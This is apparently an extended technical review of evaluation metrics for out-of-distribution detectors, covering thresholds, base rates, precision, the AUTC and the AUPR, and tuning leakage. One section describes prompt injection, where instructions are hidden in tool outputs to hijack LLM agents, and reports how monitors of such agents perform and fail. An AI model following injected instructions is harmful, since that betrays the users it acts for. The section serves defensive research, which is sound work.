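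The almond task also shows how much one detector's miss rate can vary with the type of outlier. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the detector with the best average on that task missed 93.4 percent of rye flakes and 79.4 percent of blanched peanuts, but 31.6 percent of one class of glass shards.

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses a clearer name. It treats OOD as positive and reports TPR5, the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 5 percent. This detection rate is 57 percent for A and 35 percent for B, and it equals 100 percent minus the ID-positive FPR95. Writing "miss rate at 5 percent false alarms" would avoid the ambiguity over which class is positive.

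### One threshold for all outliers

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out this mismatch in 2023. They also objected to choosing a new threshold for each outlier dataset, which happens when FPR95 fixes the detection rate.

Suppose a benchmark tests detector B on its usual outliers and on a second, easier set, whose scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Catching 95 percent of the usual outliers takes a threshold of −0.38 and produces 65 percent false alarms. Catching 95 percent of the easier ones takes a threshold of 1.36 and produces 9 percent. The benchmark would report the average, 37 percent, but a threshold with that false-alarm rate would miss about 17 percent of the usual outliers. Catching at least 95 percent of each set would mean accepting 65 percent false alarms.

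On real data, FPR95 can vary widely between outlier sets. In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) tested the detector GNNSAFE on Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, with several kinds of outlier. Its AUROC averaged 91.2 percent across the outlier sets, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, while its FPR95 averaged 50.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

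A threshold that flags 5 percent of in-distribution (ID) inputs stays the same across outlier sets, and only the miss rate changes.

A detector can miss many outliers at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of ID inputs, even when its AUROC looks good. If ID and outlier scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 90 percent misses about 43 percent of outliers at this threshold.

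The choice of metric doesn't always change which detector ranks first. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which covers nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best FPR95 for eight of them. FPR95 still adds information in those cases, because it gives an error rate that users can compare with the rate they can tolerate, as long as the paper makes clear which error it is.

### The area under the threshold curve

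The AUTC, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' alternative to the AUROC, is the area under the threshold curve. It is meant to reward a wide gap between ID and outlier scores, which leaves more room for error in choosing a threshold. With novelty scores between 0 and 1, false-alarm rate $a(t)$ and miss rate $m(t)$ at threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 a(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 m(t)\,dt\right)$$

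Lower is better. A detector that gives every ID input 0 and every outlier 1 has an AUTC of 0.

The formula turns out to be simpler than it looks. An ID input with a score of 0.3 raises a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the first integral before averaging. An outlier with a score of 0.8 gets through at every threshold from 0.8 to 1, so it adds 0.2 to the second. Averaging over all inputs gives

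$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar{S}_{\text{in}} - \bar{S}_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

where $\bar{S}_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar{S}_{\text{out}}$ are the mean scores of ID inputs and outliers. The AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between two averages and ignores how much the scores overlap.

This can produce odd rankings. For example, a detector that gives every ID input 0.4 and every outlier 0.6 separates them perfectly at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUTC is 0.4. A second detector gives a score of 1 to 30 percent of ID inputs and 80 percent of outliers, and 0 to the rest. It makes many mistakes at any threshold, yet its AUTC is 0.25, which is better.

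Many novelty scores don't lie between 0 and 1, so someone has to rescale them. pytorch-ood maps the lowest score in the test to 0 and the highest to 1. For the first of the two imaginary detectors, 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1, which lowers its AUTC from 0.4 to 0. The second detector's scores don't change, so the ranking reverses.

Rescaling also gives extreme scores a strong influence. The earlier example, with eight scores from 1 to 8, has an AUTC of 0.29. The 8 belongs to an outlier, and raising it to 80 would separate that outlier more clearly from the rest. The AUROC would stay the same, but the AUTC would worsen to 0.37 because rescaling would squeeze the other seven scores together near 0. The highest score often belongs to an outlier, so adding a new outlier dataset to the test can change the scale for all the others.

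The concern behind the AUTC is reasonable if someone picks a threshold such as 0.5 by hand. It matters much less if they set the threshold to flag 5 percent of ordinary inputs, because stretching or squeezing the scores then moves the threshold too.

### Setting a threshold from ID data

To set such a threshold, the hospital needs ordinary scans that were not used in training. A classifier tends to be more confident about its training images than about new ones, so a threshold based on training scans would usually be too low and cause too many false alarms. Guarrera and colleagues describe the usual practice of using a separate validation set from the same source as the training data.

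Suppose the hospital has $n$ such scans. It ranks them by novelty score and puts the threshold at the $k$-th highest. If the next ordinary scan comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking (ignoring ties), and it raises a false alarm if it lands in one of the top $k$. The probability of a false alarm is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

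With 1,000 scans and a threshold at the 50th-highest score, the false-alarm rate is just under 5 percent. This result doesn't depend on the detector or on the distribution of its scores, and it requires no outliers. Even with the threshold at the highest score ($k=1$), a false-alarm rate as low as 5 percent requires at least 19 scans, and a rate as low as one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

However, that probability is an average over all the validation sets that the hospital might have collected. With the one set it has, the true false-alarm rate will be a bit higher or lower. For a target rate $\alpha$, the standard deviation is about

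$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

If the target is to reject 5 percent of ID images, the standard deviation of the true rate is about 0.7 percentage points when the threshold is set on 1,000 validation images, as in OpenOOD's CIFAR benchmarks, and 0.3 points with 5,000, as in its ImageNet-1K benchmark. With 1,000 images, the true rate would usually be between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. As it rises across that range, detector B's miss rate falls from 70 to 60 percent. The error is larger relative to the target when the target is stricter. For a target of 0.1 percent with 1,000 images, the threshold is the highest validation score, and the standard deviation is as large as the target.

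If a benchmark sets the threshold on the same ID images that it uses for testing, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent by construction. In use, the rate would be only approximately 5 percent, and the benchmark does not measure the difference.

The miss rate has its own sampling error. Rozumnyi and colleagues, whose outlier set has only 655 images, calculated this error for a fixed threshold. Each outlier is either missed or detected, so if the true miss rate is $p$, the estimate from $n$ outliers has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The variance is largest at $p = 0.5$, where 655 images give a standard deviation of 1.95 percentage points and a 95 percent margin of error of less than 3.9 points.

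They checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger outlier datasets in their comparison. The standard deviation of the miss rate was 1.4 to 1.8 points across subsets, while the spread between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points. For a test of this size, the choice of outliers therefore affects the miss rate far more than their number does.

### When the mix of ordinary inputs changes

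All of this assumes that tomorrow's ordinary inputs resemble the validation set. The assumption can fail even if nothing novel turns up, because a detector usually raises more false alarms on some classes than on others. If class $j$ makes up a share $\pi_j$ of the ID inputs and has a false-alarm rate of $a_j$, the overall rate is

$$a = \sum_j \pi_j\,a_j$$

Suppose 90 percent of the hospital's validation scans show clear lungs and 10 percent show pneumonia, and the threshold flags 3 percent of the clear scans and 23 percent of the pneumonia scans. The overall false-alarm rate is 5 percent, as intended. In winter, the share of pneumonia scans rises to 40 percent. Each kind of scan looks the same as before, but the overall false-alarm rate rises to 11 percent. Statisticians call this label shift, a change in how common the classes are but not in what each class looks like.

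Guarrera and colleagues studied a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using its largest logit with the sign reversed as the novelty score. The largest logit's typical value varied by class, so a single threshold that flagged 5 percent of images overall flagged quite different shares of each class. They also simulated many random pairs of class mixes, using one mix in each pair to set the threshold and the other to test it. The more the two mixes differed, the further the false-alarm rate could deviate from 5 percent.

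In that simulation, the deviation was only about one percentage point. Guarrera and colleagues argue that even this can matter, since most inputs in use are ordinary and a small increase in the rate causes many extra alarms. They also warn that an attacker could deliberately send ordinary inputs that tend to set off the detector, until the operators make it less sensitive to real outliers. Random mixes of ten classes are a fairly mild test, though, because the overall rate approaches that of the worst class when that class dominates the inputs for a while.

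Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class. The true class of a new image is unknown, so the choice of threshold depends on the class that the classifier predicts. Each threshold is set to flag 5 percent of the validation images predicted to be in its class. If the false-alarm rate is 5 percent in every class, it is 5 percent in any mixture of them. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the rate stayed almost constant when the mix changed. It can still change slightly, because the mix also affects which mistakes the classifier makes, and therefore which images are assigned to each predicted class.

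Setting a separate threshold for each class leaves less data for each threshold. OpenOOD has 1,000 validation images for CIFAR-10, or 100 per class if they are split evenly, and the standard deviation of each class's false-alarm rate then rises to about 2.2 points. CIFAR-100 would have ten images per class and ImageNet-1K five, both fewer than the 19 needed to set a 5 percent threshold. A hospital with few scans of a rare disease would have the same difficulty. If it knew how common each disease would be in winter, it could keep a single threshold and weight the validation scans to match, but a rare disease would still contribute only a few scans.

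Neither method helps if the classes themselves start to look different. If the hospital replaces its scanner, every clear scan may get a higher novelty score, and thresholds based on the old scans would then flag too many of the new ones. The hospital would need to collect ordinary scans from the new machine and reset its thresholds.

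## Why most alarms are false when novel inputs are rare

Even when a hospital's threshold flags exactly 5 percent of ordinary scans, the share of its alarms that will be real depends on how often novel scans arrive. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes this base rate into account.

### Precision from three rates

Suppose the hospital takes 100,000 scans and one in 1,000 is novel, so 100 are novel and 99,900 are ordinary. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, detector A from the earlier examples catches 57 of the novel scans and also flags 4,995 ordinary ones. Only 57 of its 5,052 alarms are real, a precision of 1.1 percent, so radiologists checking the flagged scans would read about 88 ordinary ones for every novel one.

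In general, let $\pi$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. Correct alarms make up a share $\pi d$ of all inputs, and false alarms make up a share $(1-\pi)a$. Therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

Odds make the formula easier to read:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{a}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is novel by $d/a$, which is about 11 for detector A at this threshold. That makes an alarm quite informative, but the odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 88.

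A stricter threshold helps detector A much more than detector B, though both have the same AUROC. The table shows how each would perform on the 100,000 scans.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Novel scans caught by A | Precision of A | Novel scans caught by B | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 57 | 1.1% | 35 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 999 | 44 | 4% | 14 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 29 | 23% | 3 | 3% |
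| 0.01% | 10 | 20 | 66% | 0.7 | 7% |

For a precision of one half, false alarms and correct alarms have to be equally common, which requires

$$a = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,d$$

For a detector to reach a precision of one half, its false-alarm rate can hardly be higher than the base rate, even if it catches every novel input. In practice the false-alarm rate has to be lower, because a stricter threshold also reduces the detection rate $d$. Detector A reaches a precision of one half when it flags about one ordinary scan in 4,400, and it then catches 23 percent of novel scans. Detector B reaches the same precision only at a threshold so strict that it catches about two novel scans in a million.

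The formula relies on the detection and false-alarm rates staying the same when the base rate changes. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked it with a detector that flags sudden moves in stock-index futures prices as signs of an economic announcement. They ran the detector on three sets of dates and used official records to determine which alarms were real. Announcements occurred on 100, 82 and 10.5 percent of the dates in each set, and precision was 100, 91 and 18.3 percent, respectively. For the last set, the formula gave 17.7 percent, while averaging the precision on the first two sets would have given 95.5 percent.

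The perfect result on the first set means very little, because that set had no ordinary dates for the detector to flag by mistake. The detector's false-alarm rate was about 36 percent. Huang and colleagues used each set's own detection rate in the formula, so their check supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that a detection rate measured in one place will hold in another.

The base rate also affects which of two detectors is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images at an assumed base rate of 1 percent. A single detector has a precision of 57 percent, while an ensemble of detectors has a precision of 13 percent because its false-alarm rate is 9.4 times higher. These figures imply that the ensemble catches only about 6 percent more generated images than the single detector. In a test with equal numbers of real and generated images, the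 precisions would be about 99 and 94 percent, and the ensemble's extra false alarms would be easy to overlook.

### Axelsson and the base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge what an alarm means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being sick.

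Axelsson studied software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate was 20 in a million, or 0.002 percent.

At that base rate, even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more plausible detection rate of 70 percent, the precision would be 58 percent. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would bring the precision down to about 2 percent. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the site would have 100,000 events a day, and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would give its single security officer 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

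When novel inputs are rare, an input that raises no alarm is almost certainly not novel, but that would be almost as certain without a detector.

The later version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour much as an OOD detector does, all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson suspected that one evaluation had made false alarms look rarer than they would be in use because its ordinary network traffic varied too little between training and testing.

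He acknowledged that the base rate was his own estimate and that he knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Based on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, he thought most people would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. The required false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one event. Despite these uncertainties, the tolerable rate still depends on how many intrusions there are to find.

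### Tests in which half the inputs are attacks

The same difficulty now arises with AI agents. A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as email clients and payment services, and an attacker can hide instructions in the text a tool returns. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it. Several groups have built detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and flag sessions that look hijacked.

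*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the samples in the test sets that also included ordinary sessions, and no evaluation varied that share.

They then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. One was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used the names of the tools and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls. They set its threshold to catch 80 percent of the attacks in the training data. On 831 hijacked and 825 harmless test sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77 percent of the hijacked sessions and falsely flagged 19 percent of the harmless ones.

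Half the sessions in that test were attacks, and about 80 percent of the detector's alarms were real. If only 2 percent of sessions were attacks, this share, called precision, would fall to 7.6 percent, or 12.2 false alarms for each real one. If 0.1 percent were attacks, precision would be 0.4 percent. A neural network that read the tool calls in order had an AUROC of 0.936, but its precision was still only 24 percent at a 2 percent attack rate.

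Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The regression flagged 12 percent of plain harmless sessions but 39 percent of "hard negatives", harmless examples that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2 percent attack rate, its precision was 11.7 percent with only the plain sessions and 3.9 percent with only the hard ones. Predicting precision therefore requires both an accurate base rate and a test whose ordinary inputs resemble those in use. Otherwise, the false-alarm rate in the formula will be wrong.

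Abbasi and colleagues also hid the names of all the tools, so that none matched a tool from training. The regression's false-alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 percent and the neural network's from 4.5 to 74 percent. The neural network had ranked sessions better than the regression, but now ranked them worse. Another experiment tested detectors trained on AgentDrift on a second benchmark, AgentDojo. None did better than chance, although one of the same designs reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself.

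AlignmentCheck is a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. It needed no training on either benchmark and had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Even so, with an openly available model and a 2 percent attack rate, fewer than 10 percent of its alarms would be correct.

Abbasi and colleagues don't know the real attack rate and assume it is 2 percent. All of these detectors except AlignmentCheck also had the advantage of learning from labelled attacks, while an OOD detector usually has no labelled examples of the new inputs it must detect.

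### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate (recall) as the threshold moves. The earlier example had ID scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and OOD scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. As the threshold drops past 8 and then 7, every flagged input is an outlier, so the precision is 100 percent. Once it passes 5, the detector has flagged three outliers and one ID input, so the precision is 75 percent. Once it passes 4, the precision is 80 percent.

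A common way to calculate the area under this curve, the AUPR, is to average the precision at each outlier's score. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) / 4, or 0.89.

Now suppose the test contains ten copies of each ID input. The AUROC is still 0.875, but once the threshold has passed 5, the detector has flagged three outliers and ten ID inputs. The AUPR falls to 0.63, even though the detector and its scores are the same. AUPRs from test sets with different shares of outliers therefore aren't comparable. Hendrycks and Gimpel's two tests, for example, had the same AUROC but very different AUPRs.

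Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed a correction. Let $\pi$ be the share of outliers in the test and $\pi_0$ a reference base rate. With $TP$ correct alarms and $FP$ false alarms, the corrected precision is

$$\text{precision}_{\pi_0} = \frac{TP}{TP + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,FP}$$

The fraction in front of $FP$ weights each false alarm as if the test had the reference base rate. In the example with ten copies, a reference rate of 50 percent gives each false alarm a weight of one tenth, and the AUPR returns to 0.89. An older method discards random test examples until the proportions match the reference rate, repeats this many times and averages the results. On a credit-card fraud dataset, Siblini and colleagues got nearly the same values from their formula without repeated sampling.

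The user still has to choose $\pi_0$. Siblini and colleagues suggest using a historical average to monitor a system over time, or the lowest expected rate to judge the worst case before deployment. The choice can change which model ranks best. On four datasets where positives were very rare, setting $\pi_0$ to 50 percent produced rankings closer to those from the AUROC than to those from the uncorrected AUPR. An arbitrary reference rate can thus remove the emphasis on false alarms that led people to choose the AUPR.

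Abbasi and colleagues used this correction. Their regression's AUPR fell from 0.52 at an attack rate of 10 percent to 0.23 at 2 percent and 0.16 at 1 percent.

Many researchers think the AUPR is the better measure whenever one class is rare. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as particularly informative when OOD inputs are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general claim. They found 424 papers that make it, of which 167 cite no source and another 135 cite only papers that don't argue for it.

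They argue that the two measures weight ranking mistakes differently. Suppose a detector ranks six inputs, from highest score to lowest, as ID, OOD, OOD, ID, OOD, ID. The first and second inputs are in the wrong order, and so are the fourth and fifth. Correcting either pair raises the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.67. Correcting the top pair raises the AUPR from 0.59 to 0.76, but correcting the lower pair raises it only to 0.64.

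McDermott and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Let $T$ be the score of a random outlier, $a(T)$ the false-alarm rate with the threshold at that score, and $f(T)$ the share of all inputs that score higher. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E[a(T)], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{a(T)}{f(T)}\right]$$

where $E$ is the average over outliers. Dividing by $f(T)$, which is smallest at the strictest thresholds, gives false alarms with high scores the most weight.

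They conclude that the choice should depend on how the detector will be used. They recommend the AUROC when misses have serious consequences, since the threshold will be low and mistakes at the top of the ranking won't matter much. They also recommend the AUROC when the application isn't yet known, and the AUPR when false alarms have serious consequences. They also show that the AUPR can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. If novel scans were more frequent at one of a hospital's two sites, choosing detectors by AUPR could favour that site.

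### When mostly false alarms are acceptable

A precision of 1 percent sounds useless, but whether it is depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let $C_F$ be the cost of flagging an ordinary input and $C_M$ the extra cost of missing a novel input instead of catching it. Flagging an input pays off on average if the probability that it is novel, multiplied by $C_M$, exceeds the probability that it is ordinary, multiplied by $C_F$. In terms of the likelihood ratio $\Lambda(x)$, which measures how much more common inputs like $x$ are among outliers than among ID inputs, the rule is to flag $x$ when

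$$\Lambda(x) > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a fuller version. A classifier can also be wrong about an ordinary input, such as a blurry scan of an adult. If $r(x)$ is the expected loss from classifying $x$ when it is ordinary, the system should defer when

$$r(x) + C_M\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\Lambda(x) > C_F$$

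Leaving out $r(x)$ gives the simpler rule again. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are hard to set because they often come in different units, such as a radiologist's minutes and a patient's health. So they also worked out rules that replace the costs with limits on error rates, one of which doesn't need the base rate.

The next table shows the results of applying the simpler rule to detector A when one scan in 1,000 is novel. An unnecessary review by a radiologist has a weight of 1, and the threshold is the best one for each weight given to a miss.

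| Cost of a miss | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision | Cost per 1,000 scans without a detector | Cost per 1,000 scans with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviews | 0.1% | 29% | 22% | 20 | 15 |
| 100 reviews | 0.7% | 41% | 6% | 100 | 66 |
| 1,000 reviews | 11% | 65% | 0.6% | 1,000 | 459 |

In the last row, more than 99 percent of the alarms are false, yet the detector cuts the expected cost by more than half. Sending every scan to a radiologist would have an expected cost of 999, much higher than using the detector. In the first row, where a miss counts as only 20 reviews, using A with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have an expected cost of about 59 per 1,000 scans, nearly three times that of having no detector.

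A detector with low precision can therefore still be useful where asking for help takes little effort and an error is catastrophic. Acting on its alarms is worthwhile if the number of false alarms per real one is smaller than $C_M/C_F$, the harm from a miss divided by the burden of a false alarm. With 88 false alarms for each real one, a miss has to be more than 88 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

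The rule also qualifies McDermott and colleagues' advice. They are right that rarity alone doesn't make high scores the ones that matter, because the threshold should be lower when misses are very harmful. But rarity does raise the best threshold if the harm from each miss and each false alarm stays the same. Making novel scans ten times rarer has almost the same effect on the threshold as making each miss one-tenth as harmful.

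This calculation assumes that people handle the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson's security officer might not, because the officer has to investigate each alarm and most investigations find nothing. Deferral can be less vulnerable to this problem if the radiologist reads a flagged scan and writes the report as usual, without first deciding whether the alarm was real. If the radiologist only glances at the agent's draft before approving it, frequent false alarms could lead them to approve drafts without really checking them. The rule also considers one input at a time, whereas an agent's false alarms accumulate over the many steps of a task.

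A detector may well be worth having even when most of its alarms are false, as a hospital study shows. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested OOD detectors on a model already in use for outlining the liver in CT scans. Three readers judged that the model's outline needed major editing in 13 of 400 scans from their own institution. The best detector, which measured how much five versions of the model disagreed about the liver's surface, had an AUROC of 0.97. It caught all 13 failures and falsely flagged 12 percent of the other 387 scans, or about 46, so only about 22 percent of its alarms were correct.

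The precision was therefore about 22 percent, but staff would have had to check only about 59 of the 400 scans to find every failure. Bennett and colleagues consider the detector promising for deployment.

### Checking a low false-alarm rate

Some of the thresholds above need a false-alarm rate of one in several thousand, and proving that a detector has such a low rate takes a lot of ordinary inputs. Suppose it raises no alarms on $n$ of them. If its true false-alarm rate were $a$, the probability of this would be

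$$(1-a)^n$$

which falls to 5 percent when $a$ is about $3/n$. The data therefore can't rule out rates below $3/n$, even though the observed rate is zero. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is also common in drug safety, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, because a side effect that nobody had in a trial may still exist.

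By this rule, a detector must process 3,000 ordinary inputs without an alarm to establish a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000, and 30,000 to establish a rate below one in 10,000. The table shows how low a rate several test sets could establish if a detector raised no alarms on them.

| Test set | ID inputs | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues' liver scans | 387 | 1 in 129 |
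| Abbasi and colleagues' agent sessions | 825 | 1 in 275 |
| OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark | 45,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

None comes close to the 300,000 inputs needed to confirm Axelsson's false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. These limits hold only if the test inputs are independent and nobody used them to set the threshold. Successive frames from one camera are nearly identical, so 30,000 of them provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate photographs.

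A detector that barely meets its target will usually fail such a test. If its true rate is one in 10,000, it will raise three alarms on average in 30,000 inputs, and the chance of none is only 5 percent. A detector with half that rate would still raise no alarms only about 22 percent of the time. A larger test can allow a few alarms. For example, ten alarms in about 170,000 inputs also establish a rate below one in 10,000.

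One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which read the full text of each session, raised no alarms on the 825 harmless sessions, so its measured precision was 100 percent at any attack rate. But its actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as 0.4 percent, so they could say only that its precision was at least 77 percent at a 2 percent attack rate. At a 0.1 percent attack rate, a false-alarm rate that high would reduce precision to around 15 percent.

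Detection rates have the same problem when a test contains few outliers. Bennett and colleagues' detector caught all 13 failures at their own institution, but a detector that misses a fifth of failures would do the same about 5 percent of the time. Bennett and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the detection rate, which they computed by drawing repeated random samples from the same scans. Since those scans included no misses, the samples couldn't either.

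### How rare are novel inputs in use?

These calculations need a base rate, but very few measurements exist of how often deployed systems receive novel inputs. The rates used above for intrusions, hijacked sessions and generated images were all assumptions.

One of the few counts of how often novel inputs occur comes from driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult situations, such as furniture on the road or complicated construction zones. Automatic rules and a language model that can interpret images selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that selection, or about 0.03 percent of the total. At that base rate, detector A with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 290 false alarms for every real one.

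The figure is only a rough guide to the base rate for an OOD detector. The search looked for situations that are rare or hard for any driver, and a particular model's training data may have covered some of them well. The search rules may also have missed situations that would be new to the model. Finally, the figure is a share of miles, while a detector might score every camera frame.

Bennett and colleagues found that a deployed medical model failed on 3 percent of scans from their own institution and 5 percent of scans from elsewhere. A failure isn't the same as a novel input, and the rates also depended on who judged the failures. The most experienced radiologist alone would have put them at 10 and 12 percent.

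Measurements like these are scarce partly because they take a lot of work. A hospital can estimate precision by checking its alarms, but that doesn't show how many novel scans the detector missed. To measure the base rate directly, someone has to inspect a random sample of all scans. If one in 1,000 scans is novel, they would have to inspect about 10,000 to find ten novel ones.

Without such a sample, the hospital can still calculate precision for a range of base rates. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, detector A's precision is 10 percent if one scan in 100 is novel, 1.1 percent if one in 1,000 is, and 0.1 percent if one in 10,000 is. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that evaluations report precision at several stated attack rates, such as 1 to 10 percent. If novel inputs are as rare as the driving situations that Xu and colleagues counted, the range would have to extend far below 1 percent.

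## How tuning on outliers leaks information into the test

The precision of a detector's alarms depends on its detection rate, which researchers measure on outliers they already have. Often they have used very similar outliers to build the detector. The published rate is then higher than a user can expect on outliers nobody anticipated.

Suppose the hospital improves its detector with 500 X-rays of children from a nearby clinic, whose scanner prints a small letter in the corner of every image. The hospital fits the detector to 250 of these scans and tests it on the other 250, and the detector catches nearly all of them. It may have learned to recognise children's chests, or only the letter. This test can't show which, because the letter appears in both halves, but a test on scans without the letter from another children's clinic could.

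### Where outliers enter a detector

Outliers can influence a detector at several points.

| Choice | What leaks if the outliers resemble the test outliers |
|---|---|
| Threshold | How high the test outliers tend to score |
| Constant in the scoring function | Which version of the score separates these outliers best |
| Weights that combine several scores | Which measurements set this outlier dataset apart |
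| Checkpoint (a version of the classifier saved during training) | Which version happens to give these outliers high scores |
| Training on auxiliary outliers | What the test outliers look like |
| Method | Which approach suits these outliers |

The threshold affects error rates but not the AUROC, while the other choices can affect both. The choice of method is easy to overlook, but a researcher who tries 20 ideas and publishes the one with the best AUROC on the test outliers has tuned on those outliers, even if that method has no adjustable constants.

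Domain generalization is a neighbouring field that studies how models perform on new kinds of data. In that field, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call any choice that uses the test data "oracle selection". According to *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, they want researchers to disclose such choices, but OOD detection has not adopted this rule.

Some of the inflation is luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The checkpoint with the highest score will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Real checkpoints share test images, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. Testing the winner on fresh images from the same outlier dataset removes this bias, but not the inflation caused by the letter in the corner.

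### Tuning ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

ODIN changes the softmax baseline in two ways. It divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it shifts each pixel by a small $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's top probability. With logits of 5, 2 and 1, a temperature of 1,000 lowers the top probability from 94 percent to 33.4 percent. The probabilities become nearly equal, but the small differences that remain can still separate ID images from outliers. Shifting the pixels helps because it tends to raise the top probability more for ID images than for outliers.

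Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* and chose both constants separately for each outlier dataset. They set aside 1,000 images from each and tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest miss rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, then tested ODIN on the remaining images. This gave ODIN 210 possible settings for every test, compared with one for the softmax baseline.

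The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), has more to fit. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the detector computes a distance at each layer $\ell$:

$$D_\ell(x) = \min_c\,\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\!\top}\,\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\,\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is layer $\ell$'s output for image $x$, $\mu_{\ell,c}$ is the average output for class $c$, and $\Sigma_\ell$ describes how the outputs normally vary. The result is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to that variation. The detector shifts the pixels much as ODIN does, and a logistic regression weights each layer's distance.

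Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, describe two ways to set these weights and the size of the shift. One uses images from the test's outlier dataset, as with ODIN. The other uses adversarial examples, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier. The second way avoids real outliers, but someone still has to choose how strongly to alter the images, and the original paper doesn't discuss how.

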